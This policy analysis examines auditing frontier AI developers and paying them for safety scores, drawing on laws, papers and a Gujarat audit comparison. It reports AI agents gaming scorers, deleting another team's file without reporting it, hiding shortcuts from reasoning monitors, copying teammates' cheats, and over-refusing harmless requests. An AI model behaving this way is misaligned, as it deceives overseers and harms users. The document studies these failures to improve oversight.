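California's SB 813, as enacted, lets a verifier charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" but bars any payment that depends on the result. When the state agency in charge writes its criteria for verifiers, it must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set procedures for suspending verifiers or ending their designation. Every year, each verifier must report any funding changes that affect its independence.

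The ban on payment by result stops a company from paying only for a pass. But the company still chooses its verifier and can drop one that fails it, so a verifier paid a flat fee may still worry about being hired again next year. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit-rating agencies to agree to a similar rule requiring payment upfront. Duflo and colleagues list that agreement but knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed private auditors' incentives.

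Paying auditors the market rate is a weak safeguard too. In Gujarat the market rate was well below the cost of an honest audit, because plants wanted a favourable report and didn't care whether anyone took the measurements.

A second California law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An early draft on the legislative tracker LegiPlex would have required auditors to keep, for at least ten years, any documents they gave a client, and barred audits in which they had a financial interest. Another draft on LegiPlex would have let members of the public report misconduct by auditors on a state website. Such reports can help, but only if someone outside the audit notices a problem, whereas the re-checks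 in Gujarat did not depend on anyone complaining.

Illinois went further and made annual independent audits compulsory for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026, and the audit requirement takes effect in January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require that they be read on site and not copied. The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to describe any conflicts of interest.

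The Illinois audit mostly checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and followed its own published safety framework. Suppose one developer promises that before each release it will run six tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons, but it runs only five. Another promises two tests and runs both. The auditor would have to report a lapse only at the first developer, even though it did more testing. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves developers a lot of room to decide how much to promise.

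The developer also edits the report before anyone else sees it. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy, but may remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered by the audit rule.

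The federal discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, is the strictest of these proposals in most respects. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Verifiers would judge both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a developer could not pass just by following a weak one. They would send their reports to the center and could refer violations, which would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, to the attorney general. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the audits as semi-annual.

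The draft would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without this protection, few firms might agree to audit a company whose mistakes could cost billions. But a hospital harmed by a model that a careless verifier had approved could not sue the verifier, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main deterrent against carelessness. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to pass.

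| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Can pay depend on the result? | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | Yes, yearly | The plant | The plant | Yes, in practice | Regulator could strike it off but barely reviewed reports |
| Gujarat trial | Yes, yearly | Random draw | Central pool | No; in year two it depended on accuracy | Colleges re-measured 20% of readings |
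| California SB 813 | No | The company | The company | No | State can end its designation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly | The developer | The developer | No | Developer publishes a redacted report |
| Federal draft | Yes, twice a year | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | No rule in the official summary | Federal center receives reports and can revoke its licence |

The American rules have more in common with Gujarat's usual system than with the one that worked. They rely on qualifications, disclosure and the threat of losing a licence, while the company still chooses its auditor. None of them includes random assignment, a central pool, routine re-checks or pay for accuracy. The share of false AI audits may still be lower than Gujarat's 29%, because American regulators may enforce their rules better and a verifier with a few famous clients has a reputation to lose.

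### Could AI auditors be paid from a central pool?

Some people want to change who pays evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on money from the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims now rest on tests by developers or by vendors they choose. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, which is the closest proposal to Gujarat's pool.

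Developers could pay for the audits without choosing where their money goes. Illinois already plans to charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, and the federal draft would let the center charge both developers and verifiers. If ten developers each paid $5 million a year, a government would have $50 million a year for audits. That total is small compared with legal protection worth $200 million to a single company.

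Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack audit experience or independence. If only three firms can do the work, a developer will soon know all of them well. Developers would also object to giving auditors they didn't choose access to their most valuable secrets. A government could reduce both problems by vetting auditors in advance and picking at random from the approved list, but it would need to help more firms qualify.

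Developers now support some independence for evaluators. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer and would let them publish their concerns, provided they protect confidential information. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). California's governor asked experts to recommend whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies. Working there would give evaluators better access, but spending every day with a developer's staff may make it harder to stay impartial.

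### What a serious audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for AI audits. Under this plan, auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security. They would judge the whole company rather than a single model, because a model can do harm before its release, for instance if the developer uses it internally or someone steals it. The paper's contributors include Ball and Weil, who disagree about liability, but not every contributor endorses every claim.

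Auditors would be able to examine the model's internals, records of its training and of how the company uses its computing power, and governance documents, and to interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but an auditor still has to work out what the material proves.

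To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of all financial ties, a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit to be explored "urgently". A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American company auditors since 2002, would oversee the profession. If it repeated some of the auditors' work instead of just reading their reports, it would come closer to Gujarat's re-checks than anything in the American laws.

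Because audits vary in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and only AAL-4 would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company. A government that offered a large reward today would therefore have to accept some risk that the developer had deceived its auditor.

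Several parts of the plan would help against Goodhart's law. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company had picked, and they would protect their criteria against gaming. For each audit, they could draw 200 questions at random from a secret pool of 20,000. A developer that had trained its model on last year's 200 would see only about two of them again, on average. Auditors would also assess the whole company, which makes it harder to win a reward by perfecting one score. Findings would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed significantly, so a developer could not pass with a cautious version and then sell a riskier one under the same certificate.

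These protections fit some rewards better than others. If one auditor gives a developer 94 on its own test and another gives a rival 90 on a different test, the scores don't show which developer deserves the larger subsidy. A formula that pays by the point therefore needs a common test, which developers can study. A certificate needs only a judgment that the company meets a standard, so auditors can vary their methods more freely. But a pass mark gives people a reason to dispute borderline cases, as it did in job training.

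### Are the standards mature enough?

The Business Software Alliance thinks California is designating verifiers too early. In its letter opposing SB 813, it argues that methods for auditing AI still vary with the system, its use and the risk, so official approval could lock in poor methods. Under the law, applicants propose their own tests and methods. The alliance complains that applicants don't need a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work or independent validation of their methods, yet the state's designation will impress customers and courts. It would rather build on international standards and have companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

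The alliance speaks for companies that verifiers would audit, but its objection has some merit. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges used the same standard procedures to measure the same pollutants, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a bad audit. Two AI auditors may disagree because one is dishonest or because they used different tests. Paying auditors for accuracy can't work until there is some agreement on what an accurate answer is. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, though it thinks outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest.

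Immature standards are a stronger reason to avoid large rewards than to avoid audits. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept its logs and fixed the faults it found, and a second auditor can repeat those checks. Under SB 813, the agency must also consider existing standards and revise its criteria regularly. Self-assessment, the alliance's alternative, would give developers even more control over the results than Gujarat's plants had.

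### New York's hiring audits

Even an honest auditor achieves little if the law defines the audit too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, which it concludes was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

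The law requires employers to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias and publish the results, but it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision. Employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 may have broken the law, used no such tool or decided that theirs was exempt, and an outsider can't tell which.

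One reply is that frontier AI laws leave less room for this. Illinois defines the companies it covers by revenue and the computing power used in training, which are much easier to check than how far a manager relies on software. Another reply is that a developer seeking a reward would want to be covered, so it wouldn't claim an exemption as an employer might.

But a reward gives the developer a different reason to keep the audit narrow. The developer could seek a certificate for a well-behaved chatbot while leaving out the agents it runs internally, then use the certificate to win business for the whole company. Developers that expected to fail could stay out of a voluntary scheme. A government could address the first problem by limiting the reward to the systems and uses that the auditor examined. It would have to make the audit compulsory to address the second, even if the reward remained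 optional.

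## Whether AI safety scores are sound enough to pay on

Even when the audit is honest, a safety score is worth paying for only if it tracks how an AI system behaves in use, and continues to do so once developers are paid to raise the score. Current tests can detect large differences in safety between models, but they are much worse at measuring small differences and the risk of rare disasters. In at least one training run, a measure of cheating improved while the cheating itself probably got worse.

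### Tests do tell models apart

The best recent evidence in favour of scores comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results that the testing company launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

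*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

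| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance can't explain a gap this wide, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, far below the result for Grok 4.7. This table would help an agency choose an agent to manage its files. Developers also seem able to improve, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Faisal adds that research Anthropic published in August found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If so, the score probably reflects behavior beyond these 25 scenarios.

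The same interval is a problem for a formula that pays per percentage point. Suppose a government pays $1 million for every percentage point by which a model's cheating rate falls below 10%. The developer of Claude Opus 5.5 would receive $5.9 million at the model's measured rate of 4.1%. The correct payment would be $2.2 million if the true rate is 7.8%, and $8.8 million if it is 1.2%. A rule that only excluded models above 30% would avoid this problem, because neither end of the interval is close to that limit.

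A funder would also have to decide which test to pay on. Google's newest models rank behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best on cheating, but Faisal reports that they were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. Any overall safety score would depend on how much weight the funder gave each danger.

No government was paying developers for these results when Gray Swan measured them, so they show how well the test works without a reward. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

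### A penalty that hid the cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating. A developer can make that reasoning look better without changing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

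The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

- words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning
- features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%

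Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. If shortcuts rose in proportion to the features in the solutions, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run outside any product, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

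This is gaming in the sense used for colleges, although it was accidental. A developer paid for a low rate of admitted shortcuts would have a reason to repeat Google's mistake, or at least not to check for it.

Official evaluators know that they miss some cheating. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute had a second AI model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions and flag anything that broke the rules or went outside the task. The institute treats the rates it found as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, but this check could not find cases that the search had missed. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute measure of any model's behaviour.

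Missed cases matter more when payment depends on the score. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating, so the reported rate is 8%. If new training makes the cheating harder to spot but no less common, and the monitor catches 40% of it, the reported rate falls to 4%. A funder that pays for lower reported rates would pay the developer as much as if it had halved the cheating. To guard against this, an evaluator can plant known examples of cheating, check how many the monitor finds, and repeat the check for every new model.

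### Good behaviour that may not last outside the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better during the test than in ordinary use, so its score would overstate how safe it is. Researchers call this ability to detect tests evaluation awareness.

A test can also put the model in a different setting from the one where it is used. Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on such teams, with 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too.

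Catching the first cheat often did not prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The effect carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

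Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs when tested alone, and a hospital buys 50 copies to work together on its records. The 1% rate is accurate for a model working alone, but the hospital will only use the copies as a team. Vaid's experiments gave agents tasks where cheating was possible and showed them the cheats, so the rates in ordinary offices could be much lower. Still, the experiments show that a certificate should state the setting in which the auditor tested the system, and that rewarding single-agent results would give developers no reason to fix a problem that appears only in teams.

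### Submitting the luckiest version

A developer usually trains many versions of a model before it releases one. If it can test them all and report only the best result, some of its score will be luck.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer. The Arena ranks models by how much people like their answers, not by how safe they are, but developers could publish safety scores selectively in the same way.

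A small example shows how much this could matter for a safety certificate. A government wants models that fail no more than 1% of the time, so it sets 500 tests and allows at most 5 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1.2% is slightly too dangerous. It will fail 6 of the 500 tests on average, but the number varies, and about 45% of the time it will be 5 or fewer. If the developer can make three independent attempts and keep the best, the chance that at least one passes is

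1 − (0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55) ≈ 83%

| True failure rate | Should it pass? | Chance with one attempt | Chance with the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Yes | 96% | Over 99% |
| 1.0% | Yes, just | 62% | 94% |
| 1.2% | No | 45% | 83% |
| 2.0% | No | 7% | 18% |

Retesting is therefore most useful to developers whose models are just over the limit. With ten attempts, the 1.2% model would almost certainly pass. A rule against resubmitting the same model would not be enough to prevent this, because a developer could submit ten versions that differ in trivial ways.

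Choosing the version with the best score is gaming when the versions are equally dangerous and their scores differ only by luck. If one version really is safer, the public wants the developer to choose it. A government can keep that benefit and remove most of the luck by letting developers test privately as often as they like, then running a single test of its own, with new questions, on the version they intend to sell. The 1.2% model would again have a 45% chance of passing. The government would also need to limit how soon a developer could try again after failing.

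A longer test helps too. With 5,000 tests and at most 50 failures allowed, the 1.2% model would pass about 11% of the time on one attempt, and about 29% of the time if the best of three attempts counted. Developers whose models are clearly below the limit also benefit, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.8% fails the short test about 21% of the time but the longer one only about 5%.

### Refusing harmless requests

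If a safety test contains only dangerous requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, a model that refuses every request will get a perfect score even though it is useless.

Real models have made a milder version of this mistake. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Meta's Llama 2, a leading open model at the time, refused 38% of them outright. Later models do much better, partly because developers began testing for the problem, but a reward for refusals would push models back toward refusing harmless questions.

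Suppose 1,000 out of every million requests are dangerous. Model A refuses 99% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones, while model B refuses 100% and 30%. Per million requests, model B refuses ten more dangerous ones than model A, but also about 280,000 more harmless ones. A funder that paid only for refusing dangerous requests would give model B the larger reward.

Whether model B is worse depends on the danger. A government might accept the inconvenience if the ten requests were for help with a biological weapon, but it would not if they were for rude jokes. The test should report both numbers, and the funder should decide openly how many wrongly refused requests it will accept for each danger.

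Overcautious refusal is the way of raising a safety score that most resembles cream-skimming. The model improves its record by refusing requests that might go wrong, much as a university does by rejecting weaker applicants. The score leaves out the people who were refused, and they may go elsewhere. A doctor whose question about a drug overdose is refused, for example, might ask a less careful model.

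### Scores that rise with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that some tests that researchers called safety tests mostly measured how capable a model was. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general ability, then checked how closely scores on each safety test followed it. Scores on several tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, followed it closely, but scores on others, such as tests of whether a model resists attempts to get around its safeguards, did not.

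A developer could therefore train a larger model, get a higher truthfulness score, and present ordinary progress as safety work. If a government paid for the score, it would tend to give the most money to the developers with the most computing power, for work they were already doing. This resembles paying a job-training agency for clients who would have found work without its help. It differs from gaming and cream-skimming because the models may really have become more truthful.

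In 2025, Ren and several of the same colleagues responded with the *MASK Benchmark*, which measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers first find out what a model believes, then pressure it to say something else. A model that gives a wrong answer because it believes that answer counts as inaccurate, but not as dishonest. The researchers found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Before paying on any test, a funder could similarly check whether models' general ability already predicts their scores.

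The problem matters less for a minimum standard than for a subsidy. An agency that only wants to buy a truthful model need not care whether safety research or more computing power made the model truthful.

### Harms too rare to count

The calculations so far cover failures that happen often enough to count. The disasters people worry about most should be far rarer, and a test that finds no failures may still provide little evidence about them.

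If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an evaluator needs this chance to be 5% or less. For small values of p, that works out at roughly

p = 3 / n

If a model passes all 500 tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.6%. A model that receives 100 million requests a day could therefore have a perfect score and still fail 600,000 times a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, which would still allow up to 100 failures a day, the evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

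Testing on this scale is possible but expensive. Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules and succeeded 157,308 times. The 26 models tested faced an average of about 219,000 attempts each. Even if a model had never failed, that many attempts would have ruled out only failure rates above roughly one in 73,000.

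An evaluator can save effort by testing only the kinds of requests that could lead to serious harm. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about dangerous chemistry, and a model can do serious harm only when answering one of those. If the model handled about 300 of these requests without a failure, that would rule out a failure rate above 1% among them, or one in a million across all requests. But the evaluator has to know how common such requests are, and the 300 have to resemble what dangerous people will ask.

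It is hard to make a test resemble real attacks because attackers look for whatever the test left out. In Gray Swan's contest, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants made a successful attack, and they averaged 133 each. An evaluator who had hired only from the other 3,329 would have given every model a perfect score.

Attackers can also keep trying, so a score for single attempts is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could do. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra got past its safeguards 1.4% of the time, one of the better results. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and the company may close the account. Still, Faisal reports that Gray Swan found safeguards against chemical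 and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

A government therefore can't base a reward for preventing catastrophes on a count of failures alone. It could pay developers to avoid failures that are common enough to measure, such as deleting other people's files, but a good record on those might be weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. A driver who never scratches the car is probably more careful than average, but nobody would use that record to estimate the chance of a fatal crash to within one in a million.

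### Would a broader test solve the problem?

Many of these weaknesses come from things that a test leaves out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that no practical test can cover enough to fix this. They take Holmström and Milgrom's theory of imperfect performance measures for employees and apply it to an AI model trained by a designer.

Their main result needs only a few assumptions. The quality of the model's work has several aspects, the evaluation measures fewer of them than exist, the model responds to the evaluation, and it has limited effort to divide among them. Let w be how much the designer values an aspect and r how much the evaluation rewards it. The model then behaves as if the aspects had these weights:

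measured aspect: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured aspect: (1 − λ)w

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's actual goal, drives the model's behaviour. At λ = 0, the model would do what the designer wants whether or not anyone measured it.

Take a model with two aspects of quality, refusing dangerous requests and not misleading its users. The designer values both equally, but the evaluation measures only refusals, so w = 1 for both and r = 1 for refusals. Suppose also that quality is the square root of effort, so extra effort helps less and less. The model then divides its effort in proportion to the square of each weight. With 100 units of effort, the results are:

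| λ | Effort on refusals | Effort on not misleading users | Measured quality | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |

At λ = 0.5, the score is 26% higher than it should be, and total quality is 5% lower. Wang and Huang prove more generally that whenever the evaluation leaves something out and λ is above zero, the model puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects, and the overall result is worse than the best one possible with the same effort. The problem would remain unless a different training method brought λ down to zero or another measure made the evaluation cover everything, as a mathematical proof about a simple program might.

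Measured aspects can also receive the wrong amount of effort. If people who rate a model's answers prefer flattering ones, the weight that training gives to pleasing the user (r) is larger than its true value (w), and the model flatters too much. Wang and Huang propose dividing each aspect's weight in the model's behaviour by its true value to rank where a model is likely to do too much or too little. Developers can often calculate r directly from the software that scores the model during training, whereas no employer can do this with a human manager's opinions. An auditor with access to that software could use the ranking to decide what to test.

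A reward could still do more good than harm. Wang and Huang compare the result with a perfect division of the same total effort, but a reward might increase the total. In the example with λ = 0.5, raising the effort from 100 units to 111 would bring total quality back to 14.14. If a subsidy led a developer to do 20% more safety work, the public would be better off despite the distortion.

Their second result concerns agents that use tools, such as web browsers, email and payment systems. An evaluator has to check how an agent uses each tool, and also how it combines them. An agent might read email correctly and make payments correctly, but pay an invoice that arrived in a fraudulent email. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. Suppose every pair matters and evaluators can afford two checks per tool:

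| Tools | Things to check | Checks carried out | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 1,275 | 100 | 8% |

Wang and Huang prove that the share of tool pairs tested falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They count every pair equally, however little harm it could do. If a few dozen pairs, such as email with payments, account for most of the danger, evaluators who choose well can cover most of the risk with 8% of the checks.

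Their further conclusion, that the distortion must keep growing as coverage falls, doesn't follow from what they proved, and the same example contradicts it. With λ = 0.5 and rewards of 1 for each measured aspect, quality is 5% below the best possible when the evaluation covers half the aspects, but only 3% below when it covers 8%. The gap shrinks because a test that covers very few aspects draws little effort away from the rest.

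The conclusion does hold if the total reward stays the same as the test gets narrower, because each measured aspect then earns more. If the total reward always equals the total value of all the aspects, the shortfall grows from 11% at half coverage to about 50% at 8% coverage. Public rewards often work this way. A certificate that brings legal protection is worth the same to a developer whether the auditor checks 100 things or 10, so each thing checked counts for far more when there are only 10.

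Wang and Huang are more tentative about models that weaken the evaluation itself. They conjecture that a model below some level of ability puts all its effort into the work, though not always into the right parts of it, and that above that level it starts to spend some effort on making its output harder to assess. They also conjecture that, over some range, making the model more capable may leave the designer worse off, because the evaluation gets worse faster than the work gets better. They analyze both ideas only partially, and both depend on an extra assumption that evaluations cover less as models become more capable.

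In Google's training accident, a penalty during training made the model's cheating harder to detect, and nothing suggests that the model had crossed a threshold of ability. The July attack on Hugging Face is a closer match to the conjecture. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. They were working on the scorer instead of the task, as the conjecture predicts for capable models. A proper test of the conjecture would give weaker and stronger models the same task and scorer, and measure how much effort each model puts into the scorer.

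## How far the comparison with colleges holds for contracts, liability relief and subsidies

Most of the evidence on measured rewards comes from public bodies such as colleges. A frontier AI developer can change its product much faster than a college can, earns most of its money from private customers, and might cause new kinds of harm. Rewards would probably change a developer's safety score more than they changed graduation rates, through both real safety work and gaming of the measure. A government would also find it harder than with colleges to tell whether real work or gaming had raised the score.

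### How developers differ from colleges

Graduation rates take years to change, while a developer can retrain and retest a model within weeks, and then do it again. This speed helps honest developers, as Anthropic's falling cheating rates suggest, but it helps those who game the measure just as much. A college that wants easier grading needs many instructors to go along, and some will object. A developer may need to change only one training setting, as Google did by accident.

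Other differences make gaming harder for AI developers than for colleges. Colleges mark most of their own students' work, whereas an outsider can write the test questions for an AI model. Three evaluators can also test the same model separately and compare results, but a college education can't be repeated on the same student. There are so few frontier developers that inspectors could spend months at each one.

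AI developers have investors, but they can also have a public mission, as colleges do. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors could cite that duty to justify rejecting a profitable way to game a test, though the duty doesn't clearly require them to reject it.

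| | Colleges | Frontier developers | Likely effect on gaming by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to change a result | Years | Weeks or months | More |
| People who have to cooperate | Many instructors | A small training team | More |
| Who writes the test | Mostly the college | Often an outsider | Less |
| Repeating a measurement | Impossible with the same student | Easy with the same model | Less |
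| Number of recipients | Hundreds | A handful | Less, if inspectors look closely |
| Share of revenue from the funder | About a quarter, on average | Very small | Less, but also less real improvement |

With so few developers, it would be hard to tell whether a reward worked. Suppose six developers apply for a reward and a government picks three at random to receive it. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so even if the reward had no effect, the three chosen would improve the most one time in 20. Any less clear result would be weaker evidence that the reward worked. Researchers studying colleges could compare states with and without performance funding. A similar comparison between countries would be harder because developers sell much the same models everywhere, so a reward in one country would affect the models sold in the others.

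Catastrophes are too rare to be a useful measure of whether a reward works. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing one, and a reward would halve that chance. Over 20 years, the chance of no catastrophe is 37% without the reward and 61% with it, so 20 years without one would be only weak evidence that the reward had worked.

### Contracts are small beside developers' sales

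In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI prototype contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*), so the maximum value of its contract equals about 26 hours of revenue at that rate.

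OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn, so it earned the same amount in about a day and a half. The contracts are small under either company's accounting method, though the two companies' revenue figures aren't directly comparable. When a customer buys AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

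Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in one year, the payment would equal about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. In the typical state with performance funding, a little under 2% of a college's income depended on results, and the effects were weak.

The federal government spends much more on AI than these four contracts are worth. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, reports that agencies have committed $7.2 billion and that their AI contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. But the firms with the most contract value are established contractors such as Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton, not frontier developers. A safety condition could still affect frontier developers if it required these contractors to use certified models.

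Some developers charge the government almost nothing. Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency for a year and has extended the deal to February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). If all 441 federal agencies signed up, Google would collect $207. It presumably hopes to charge more later. OpenAI has already moved to charging by use, in a deal that runs through 2028 (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). As agencies use AI more, a safety condition will put more money at stake.

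A contract can matter even if it is a tiny part of a company's sales. A developer that would earn $20 million in profit from a contract has a good reason to spend $5 million on a safeguard the contract requires, or a smaller sum on gaming the test. A government contract may also reassure banks and hospitals, which buy far more than the government does.

### What the largest buyer wants

The Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of the potential value of federal AI contracts. The Commerce Department has contracts worth $197 million and NASA has $45 million, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). A safety condition that only civilian agencies adopted would therefore cover at most 1.1% of the potential value.

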